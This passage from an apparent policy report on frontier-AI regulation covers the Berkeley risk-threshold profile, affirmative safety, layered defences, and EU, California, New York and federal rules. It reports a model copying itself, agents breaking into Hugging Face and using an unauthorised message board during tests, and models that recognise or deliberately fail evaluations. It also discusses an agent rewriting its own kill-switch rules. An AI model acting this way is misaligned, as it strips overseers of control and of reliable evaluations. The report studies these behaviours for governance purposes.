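2. Take responsibility for the risks that the organization is best placed to assess or reduce (Govern 2.1).
3. Set thresholds for unacceptable risk (Map 1.5).
4. Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and impacts (Map 1.1).
5. Determine whether the model could have severe or catastrophic impacts (Map 5.1).
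6. Have red teams search for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses (Measure 1.1).
7. Track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet (Measures 1.1 and 3.2).
8. Apply safeguards throughout the model's life, such as independent audits and gradual increases in scale (Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4).
9. Report risk factors to people inside and outside the organization (Govern 4.2).

Most of these steps have some basis in the AI RMF. The main change is that the Berkeley team selected a minimum set of steps, whereas NIST lets organizations choose freely among 72 subcategories. Under Step 2, a small hospital also doesn't have to test whether its supplier's model can help with biological weapons, because the model's developer is responsible for that testing.

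NIST declined to prescribe a risk tolerance, and the advice on thresholds partly fills that gap. Barrett and colleagues say that a threshold should reflect "broadly recognized notions of unacceptable risks" to society as well as the organization's own tolerance. They suggest a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the threshold, especially for frontier models. But the developer still decides which notions are broadly recognized, so a company with a high risk tolerance could follow this advice without changing much.

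The profile also covers research models and models that a company never plans to release, so it would have covered the OpenAI research model involved in the Hugging Face intrusion.

The team tried out the first edition on GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2023) explain that they rated how fully each model's developer had carried out each step as high, medium or low, or as "unclear" if they found too little information. They had only public documents, and all four models were already on the market. The trial was a fair check of whether outsiders can apply the steps, but it could not test whether following them during training would have changed a developer's decisions.

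### A self-copying model and the autonomy threshold

A companion paper from the same Berkeley center, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, contains more specific thresholds. Under one of them, a model poses an intolerable risk if it can replicate itself or move its own weights to another computer.

This threshold can be applied to the Qwen model that, in Palisade's 2026 experiment, copied itself in 33 percent of the runs it did not refuse. Suppose its developer had obtained this result before release.

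The threshold concerns what a model can do, so it makes no difference that researchers told the model to copy itself. The threshold does not specify a success rate, but a model that succeeds a third of the time is plainly capable. The Berkeley team regards self-replication as a red line and wants the threshold several levels below it, to leave a margin of safety for uncertainty about what a model can do. A model that can already copy itself under easy conditions has probably used up that margin, even if, as the developer might object, it would do worse against a real company than against servers with a known weakness and no defenses.

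The developer also could not rely on training the model to refuse. The team advises leaving safeguards out of the calculation for some thresholds, since users can often get around them or remove them by training the model further. That is especially easy when anyone can download the weights, as with Qwen.

The developer's best remaining argument would be that other models can already do the same thing, so one more adds little risk. The Berkeley team rejects this argument for models with downloadable weights, because if each developer compared its new model only with those already available, every release could be slightly more dangerous than the last and still look acceptable. So under this threshold, the developer should not publish the weights.

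The verdict comes too late for this Qwen model, because its weights are already public and nobody can recall them. The threshold would have an effect only if a developer ran a test like Palisade's before release.

### Thresholds for weapons and deception

The Berkeley team's CBRN threshold is numerical. A model poses an intolerable risk if, at any stage of an attack, it increases the attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points. The earlier example of a weapons project had three steps, at which a novice succeeded 50, 50 and 1 percent of the time. Three invented models would fare as follows:

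| What the model does | Increase at that step | Chance of overall success | Intolerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the first step certain | 50 points | From 0.25% to 0.5% | Yes |
| Raises the third step to 50% | 49 points | From 0.25% to 12.5% | Yes |
| Raises the third step to 20% | 19 points | From 0.25% to 5% | No |

The threshold catches the second model, which is the most dangerous. But it also catches the first, which only doubles the overall chance, and misses the third, which multiplies that chance by 20. This happens because the rule gives every step equal weight and measures increases in percentage points, which makes a large relative increase from a very low starting rate look small.

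The team has another rule for evaluators who compare a model's users with experts. It treats a model as intolerable if it brings novices at least halfway to expert performance and the gain is at least 10 percentage points. Under that rule, the third model would be intolerable only if experts succeeded at the third step no more than 39 percent of the time. A limit on the factor by which a model multiplies the overall chance of success would rank the three models better, but evaluators would need a good estimate for every step.

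The team's general threshold for deception is that a model must not be capable of "substantially and persistently deceiving its evaluators." Nobody can reliably detect such deception, so the team suggests measuring a model's ability to recognize a test, which a deceptive model would need. A model that guesses will correctly tell a test from ordinary use half the time. Under the proposal, a developer should stop scaling up a model that is right 60 percent of the time or more, unless the developer has strong evidence that the model's goals are safe.

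A small test can't settle whether a model's accuracy is below 60 percent. If a model gets 55 of 100 questions right, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 45 to 65 percent. If it gets 550 of 1,000 right, the interval narrows to about 52 to 58 percent, which is entirely below the threshold. The team recommends more testing whenever the interval includes the threshold.

The team acknowledges that a model that recognized the test could answer at random on purpose and score 50 percent, a problem that more questions would not solve. The team therefore calls this threshold preliminary and has less confidence in it than in the general one. The threshold may also be out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a developer that followed the 60 percent rule might already have had to stop.

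### Proof of safety or layers of defense

Under the Berkeley thresholds, a developer may generally proceed unless tests find something alarming. Wasil and colleagues reverse the burden of proof with a system they call affirmative safety, in which a developer must show that it meets every limit set by regulators before it may proceed.

They suggest limits of 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for widespread discrimination and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The same procedure could therefore cover both extreme risks and familiar harms. Evidence could come from a model's behavior, its internal workings or how the developer trained it. Regulators would also look at the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

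One proposed test shows what evidence about internal workings might look like. Researchers prepare two models that give identical answers. One follows instructions sincerely, and the other would disregard them if it concluded nobody was watching. The developer must tell them apart using only tools that examine the models' internals.

A developer that guessed would get ten pairs right in a row only once in 1,024 attempts, so a perfect score would be good evidence that the tools work better than chance, but very weak evidence that they are reliable enough. By the earlier formula for clean trials, ten successes out of ten are consistent with an error rate as high as 26 percent, far above 1 in 100,000. Researchers would also have made the deceptive models on purpose, and a model that became deceptive by accident might differ internally. Wasil and colleagues conceded in 2024 that this kind of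 research had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety.

Cybersecurity offers a less demanding model. Security engineers assume that any single defense may fail, so they put others behind it. Many of the precautions that Barrett and colleagues proposed in 2022 come from this tradition, including giving an AI system only the access it needs for its task, blocking every other connection by default, and consulting public catalogs of attackers' techniques when looking for weaknesses.

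Layers can greatly reduce risk if they fail independently. Suppose each of three layers misses one dangerous action in ten:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Only 1 dangerous action in 1,000 would get through. But suppose that a single mistake disables all three layers 5 percent of the time:

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.051

About 1 in 20 would then get through, and a fourth layer that depended on the same setting would hardly help. The 2026 incidents suggest that shared failures are a real concern. In Anthropic's tests, for example, one configuration error both opened the network and made the models' instructions false. A capable agent can increase the risk by searching all the layers for a weakness they share.

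The choice between the two approaches depends largely on what should happen when nobody can prove that a model is safe. An engineer can start adding layers today without knowing any probabilities, but this approach has no natural stopping point, since a company can always respond to a problem by adding another layer. Affirmative safety has a clear one, but if regulators applied its illustrative limits now, no honest developer could show that a frontier model met them. Critics would call that standard unworkable, while supporters could reply that a company that cannot show its product is safe should not be selling it.

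A regulator could combine the two. Developers could present their layers of defense as evidence, along with tests of how often the layers fail together, and the regulator could start with limits that the available evidence can support.

### Objections and replies

NIST could not simply have adopted all of this, because it wanted the AI RMF to be "broadly adoptable" and neutral between legal systems. The framework serves every industry, and thresholds meant for a few AI companies would be out of place in a text that hospitals and banks also use. Barrett and colleagues therefore kept their proposed passages short and separate, so that NIST could accept one without the rest. They left more technical material for a profile, and pointed out that NIST had already written profiles on problems common to many industries, such as ransomware.

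This answers the objection about format, and NIST's later Generative AI Profile suggests the agency came to see profiles as suitable for such material. But a profile still needs consensus. People in different industries can agree fairly easily that a company should list possible misuses, but they are much less likely to agree on how large an increase in an attacker's chances is intolerable.

Cost is a more serious objection for some companies than for others. Barrett and colleagues sort AI systems into a few large general-purpose models, the applications built on them, and many small standalone systems. They expect the first group to bear most of the cost, the second very little and the third none. But the Berkeley profile covers general-purpose model developers of any size, so a startup with ten employees would face the same nine steps as OpenAI. The team justifies this by arguing that people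 can misuse a model no matter who built it.

That reasoning is sound, but a rule the startup can't afford to follow won't protect anyone. The Berkeley team's advice on testing would reduce the burden somewhat. A developer can start with an inexpensive public benchmark and pay experts to examine the model in depth only if the score suggests dangerous abilities.

The hardest objection to answer is that the measurements are weak. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described methods for assessing the risks of general-purpose AI as "too nascent for good quantitative analysis." The Berkeley team responds to this objection by recommending "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety.

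Whether that is good enough depends on what the threshold measures. Evaluators can compare novices' performance with and without a model accurately enough for a safety margin to cover much of the error. Estimates of the probability of a catastrophe are too uncertain for this. The two estimates in the earlier example of a self-copying agent differed by a factor of 5,000, and a margin wide enough to cover that range could rule out almost any model. For now, limits on what a model can do are therefore more practical than limits on the probability of a catastrophe.

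In February 2026 the Berkeley center published a companion profile for AI agents, arguing that guidance centered on models does not adequately address agents' risks, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). The profile covers self-replication, collusion between agents and attempts to undermine oversight. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) praises it for identifying real risks but argues that its controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address." For example, an off-switch is little use if the agent can change the rules that determine when the switch operates.

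Barrett and colleagues had raised a version of this problem in 2022, warning that advanced systems might need special design to stop them from circumventing an off-switch. Placing the switch outside the agent's reach, in the data center's power or network controls, would help, but not against an agent that had already copied itself elsewhere or hid its behavior so well that nobody thought to use the switch.

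### Adoption

Outsiders cannot easily tell how many developers follow these extensions, because the Berkeley researchers based much of their advice on what leading companies already did. A company may list misuses and hire red teams without ever having read the profile. OpenAI, for example, had published a list of possible misuses of GPT-2 in 2019, and the profile cites this as a model for others.

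The researchers clearly borrowed some material too. In version 1.1 of their profile, Barrett and colleagues added actions from NIST's Generative AI Profile. The 25-point threshold for CBRN misuse matches a warning level Anthropic already used. Anthropic set its red line higher, at the point where a non-expert reaches the level of a human expert, so the Berkeley team was in effect recommending that developers stop where Anthropic only issued a warning.

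Companies have accepted the general idea of thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them promised to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. That promise came before the Berkeley team published its numbers, and it let each company choose its own thresholds. Nine months later, no developer had stated an explicit risk tolerance. Affirmative safety would also need a regulator with the power to set limits and reject a developer's evidence, and NIST has no such power over AI developers.

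Barrett and colleagues at Berkeley did not expect voluntary use to be enough. In December 2023, soon after a struggle over OpenAI's leadership, they warned that commitments are fragile when they depend on executives' support. They wanted Congress to make standards mandatory for developers of the most capable models and to give regulators the authority and money to enforce them.

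## General frameworks or separate rules for frontier AI

Barrett and colleagues wanted both a profile of NIST's framework for all developers of general-purpose models and a law for the few that build the most capable models. Many others want only one of the two.

### Three positions

Some want to extend general frameworks to cover frontier AI. In 2022, the Foundation for American Innovation asked NIST to make unlikely but severe risks central to the AI RMF. TC260's framework covers both biased chatbots and models that escape human control. With a single framework, organizations have only one vocabulary to learn, and a company that moves into riskier work doesn't have to switch to different rules.

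Others want separate, binding rules for a handful of developers. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organizations asked Senate leaders to let the government, "not AI companies," set enforceable safety standards for advanced AI. OpenAI also wants special rules. Its paper *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* calls for a focus on the "highest-consequence risks" without new barriers for startups. According to Stanciuc (2026), the company later asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, including evaluations that a model must pass before deployment.

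A layered approach keeps a general framework for everyone and adds duties for frontier AI. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, based on standards that industry already uses. The EU's AI Act similarly covers many kinds of AI in one law and adds duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

### The argument for separate rules

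The case for separate rules has four premises:

1. Only a few companies can build the models that pose extreme risks.
2. The harm could be too severe to put right afterward.
3. Some of the danger arises before anyone deploys the model.
4. Developers' own incentives are too weak to control it.
5. Therefore governments should write binding rules for those companies, apart from any general framework.

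The first premise is true of the companies that create new capabilities but not of everyone who can use them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people can run the model or train it further. Rules for a few developers can still work, but only if they apply before the weights are published.

The second premise is plausible for engineered pandemics and for some kinds of loss of control. It supports acting early, but a general framework can include that advice too, and the AI RMF already gives top priority to risks of death or serious injury. NIST can't make anyone comply, however, so severity is a better argument for making a framework legally binding than for writing a separate one for frontier AI.

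The 2026 incidents settled the third premise, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. The fourth rests on the economic argument that a company can lose at most what it is worth. That argument is strong for the largest harms, but a law corrects the incentive only if its penalties are large enough, and some of the penalties described below are tiny.

Premises 2 to 4 would justify binding rules for anyone who creates such a risk. Only premise 1 justifies limiting those rules to a few companies. If cheaper training let hundreds of companies build dangerous models, the argument would support extending the binding rules to them, not returning to voluntary ones.

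### Who the existing laws cover, and what they threaten

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Computing threshold for training | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
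| Size of harm | No fixed number | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Same as California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

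A company with annual sales of $20 billion could owe a $600 million fine in the EU, which is 600 times California's $1 million maximum for one violation. California's maximum would take 0.02 percent of the $5 billion that the developer in the earlier example expected to earn from a dangerous model.

### The EU Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. Systemic risk covers large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing the code is optional, and providers that don't sign must still meet the duties. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's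 first requests for information* notes that a provider may comply in another way.

The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model," and lists self-replication and deception among the possible sources. Unlike Apollo's definition, the Code's does not require an estimate of damage, so it would cover a hidden copy of a model that had done no harm yet.

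A signatory writes a safety framework with measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. It then tests the model, usually with both its own and outside evaluators, and may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before release. As under the AI RMF, the signatory chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it has to write them down, and a regulator can object if it finds them too lax.

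The lawmakers who had negotiated the Act protested against the focus on a few extreme risks. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they complained that a draft had made it "entirely voluntary" to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Under the final Code, providers are to consider such risks when they look for systemic ones, but these risks are not among the four that every provider must assess. This is better evidence for the distraction argument than most of what its supporters cite, because the choice to focus on extreme risks visibly weakened the treatment of other harms in the same text.

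### California's SB 53

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to harm of the size in the table through a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade "the control of its frontier developer or user." Fifty deaths is far below the scale of a whole society, but other industries use even lower thresholds. An international standard for electronic safety systems, cited by Wasil and colleagues, classifies any failure that kills more than one person as catastrophic.

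Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, when they would act and how they secure their models. The framework must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, developers must send a summary of their internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects whistleblowers.

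*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. It presents the resulting evidence as a main benefit, since legislators can use it to write better rules later.

The weakness of SB 53 is that the state mostly holds a company to its own promises. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's framework called for. OpenAI disputed that reading of its framework. A company that had promised less would not have faced this complaint, and SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks if they publish the change and a reason for it.

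California's reporting rule also fits the Hugging Face intrusion poorly. Loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The rule does cover a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents used an unauthorized message board, which might qualify, but a lawyer could dispute whether they deceived OpenAI and whether the risk increased materially. The EU Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is injured, and gives a signatory five days to report one after learning that its model was involved.

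### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Of the three regimes, this version came closest to a legal limit on risk set by someone other than the developer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition of amendments, which removed the ban, cut the penalties and brought the definitions into line with California's.

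The final law adds an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee frontier developers and gives those developers 72 hours to report incidents. Its definition of a reportable loss of control follows California's, so the shorter deadline would not have applied to an intrusion that injured nobody.

### How the laws refer back to general standards

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a large developer to explain how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. The AI RMF and ISO 42001 both qualify. Anything NIST left out of the AI RMF can therefore also be missing from a binding document. For example, a developer could cite the AI RMF, set its own risk tolerance, and satisfy this part of the law.

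In Europe, the Code is a stopgap until formal European standards exist, which providers can then follow instead. The people who write those standards will decide how much of the Code's detail to keep.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a sample safety framework drawn mainly from the EU chapter and partly from SB 53. It warned that the sample might not fully comply and said it did not believe the sample "reduces risks to acceptable levels." A company can therefore come close to satisfying both regimes on paper with a framework that METR considers inadequate.

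### The case against separate rules

A threshold based on computing power gets out of date as training methods improve. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would, in two years, take:

10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

A newcomer's model could then be as dangerous as the ones legislators had in mind while using only about a ninth of the computing power that triggers the state laws. The EU's lower threshold would still cover it, though not for much longer. Legislators can plan for this by providing for updates. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold without a new law, and from 2027 a California agency must recommend updates to the state's definitions each year.

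Capability thresholds would last longer, but they need reliable tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that OpenAI's proposed federal rules depend on things that "do not yet exist," including measures of loss of control and a system of certified assessors. Its main concern is doing things in the wrong order. A law that required audits before competent auditors existed might produce certificates that mean little.

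Overlapping rules also burden companies. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing and that a federal law should replace it. But the rules have more in common than "patchwork" implies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same four measures recurring in state and international rules for frontier developers, including a safety framework that the developer keeps up to date. A company can meet different reporting deadlines by following the shortest one. Differences over what counts as an incident are harder to handle, because a company may have to report an event to the EU but not to California.

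Narrow definitions leave gaps for smaller developers. A laboratory that trained a very capable model for its own research would not have to write a framework in either state if it had no revenue. Yet the worst incidents of 2026 happened during internal research. Specialized biological models are another gap, because neither state law has an equivalent to the lower threshold that Biden's 2023 order set for them.

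Open-weight models are hard to regulate under any regime because a developer can't recall one after an incident. A regulator that relied mainly on incident reports would learn of a problem too late to do much about it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a British parliamentary report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, proposes stronger safeguards before "irreversible release."

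Defenders of voluntary texts add that an agency can revise guidance faster than a legislature can amend a law. The record is mixed, since TC260 has revised its framework every year, but NIST's AI RMF dates from January 2023 and AI 800-1 has been a draft since July 2024. Companies can also weaken voluntary texts quickly, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they reduced the role of self-replication in their safety policies. California's combination of a short law and detailed company frameworks keeps most of the flexibility and at least makes such changes public.

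None of these objections is a sufficient reason to reject separate rules. They are mostly reasons to let a regulator change the definitions and to keep a general framework for everyone the definitions exclude, which favors the layered approach.

### Federal bills

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to put them through an Energy Department testing program before deployment. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the department would have 360 days after enactment to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress.

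The bill's definition of loss of control, quoted by Stix and colleagues, lists seven kinds of behavior joined by "or," so any one of them is enough. Some are serious, such as subverting "oversight or shutdown mechanisms," but another is behaving contrary to instructions. Read literally, the definition would cover a chatbot that wrote 600 words when its user asked for 500. The phrase "harmful to humanity" appears only in the last item, and it isn't clear that it limits the others. SB 53, by contrast, is too narrow, because a developer must report an incident as loss of control only if someone is injured.

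Three newer proposals before Congress in early December 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Proposal | Who tests models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | A license before each release |
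| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, and limits on how fast capabilities may grow |

The SAFE AI Act draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as the companies that models broke into in 2026. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long. The Institute for Security and Technology's warning suggests that a regulator may need about that long to hire and train evaluators. The draft partly resolves this conflict by giving the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt work almost at once.

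Narrower bills each address a single gap. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes one that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would improve tracking of AI security and safety incidents.

A Senate draft in September would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), but the three December proposals would all leave stronger state laws in place. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* suggests a compromise in which a strong federal law could take over cybersecurity, weapons and loss of control, while states remained free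 to legislate on everything else. This would suit extreme risks fairly well, since an engineered pandemic would spread across state borders.

Meanwhile, the executive branch already controls some releases. In a second paper, published in August, ARI (2026) says the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases on "unspecified criteria." The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says this amounts to a licensing regime and objects that Congress never authorized it. Although the administration publicly praises self-regulation, the United States may have separate rules for frontier AI that outsiders can't read. Developers can't plan around secret criteria, and nobody outside the government can judge whether those criteria address loss of control.

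### The hazard-level proposal

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy outline from November, proposes that the government sort AI models into hazard levels, much as the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets biosafety levels for laboratories. The outline has no named author, sponsor or bill number, so it is an idea for legislation that Congress cannot yet vote on.

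NIST would set the levels together with the national laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each would require its own safeguards. The agencies would have six months to publish them. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities, but only on matters of national security. A separate part would require defense contractors to disclose known risks, and contractors that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil penalties.

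A common scale would set the same limit for every company, filling the clearest gap in the AI RMF. It would also involve NIST in writing binding rules, so the agency's general vocabulary and the frontier rules could develop together.

The analogy with biosafety is imperfect. Laboratory staff know which organism they are handling and, from experience, how it spreads. A model's hazard level would depend on tests that a capable model might recognize and deliberately fail. Six months is also very little time to agree on a scale for loss of control, since official definitions still differ on whether anyone has to be hurt for it to count. The agencies could start with weapons, for which they have better tests, and assign a high level to any model that has broken out of a test environment until its developer explains why it did so.

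### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

In October the Commission turned its attention to the summer's incidents. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* records a special meeting on loss of control on October 9. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The Commission asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot escape. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also asked how many incidents there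 had been, where they had affected the EU, and whether newer models were becoming harder to monitor.

Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that officials had sent requests and were assessing the replies.

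### The research exemption

The AI Act does not apply to "research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover the summer's incidents, because they happened during tests. The Act's structure supports their argument. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) describes the Act as treating AI as a product, and a model that nobody outside the company can buy or use is hardly a product yet.

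There are decent arguments against applying the exemption. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use, and that word would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The exemption covers only testing done before a model goes on the market, so it would not cover new tests of a model already on sale. It also excludes testing in real-world conditions. A regulator could argue that a test became a real-world one when the agents reached Hugging Face, although the Act's definition seems to be written for planned trials.

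The Commission's sources suggest a more promising route, treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Both companies sell models in the EU and have duties for them. If the same staff, servers and safeguards serve both released and unreleased models, an escape by an unreleased model is evidence about how the company protects its released ones. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. This gives the view some support, though a cautious company might notify the EU without conceding that it had to.

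Enforcement so far has shown that a regulator can get answers about internal tests, but not that it can punish what it finds. If the Commission's interpretation is rejected, a developer could keep its most dangerous model outside the main EU rules by never releasing it. California's law avoids this dispute by explicitly covering internal use, but its penalties are small and its reporting rule is narrow.

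Newer proposals would regulate more of what developers do internally. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report catastrophic risk from internal use, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act draft would have government evaluators test models before companies deploy them internally. Such testing would not have been enough to prevent the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the models responsible were already being tested, and AISI found that a government's test can leak as well. The British committee's proposal for "enforceable containment" addresses this problem more directly, because developers would have a duty to contain models during tests.
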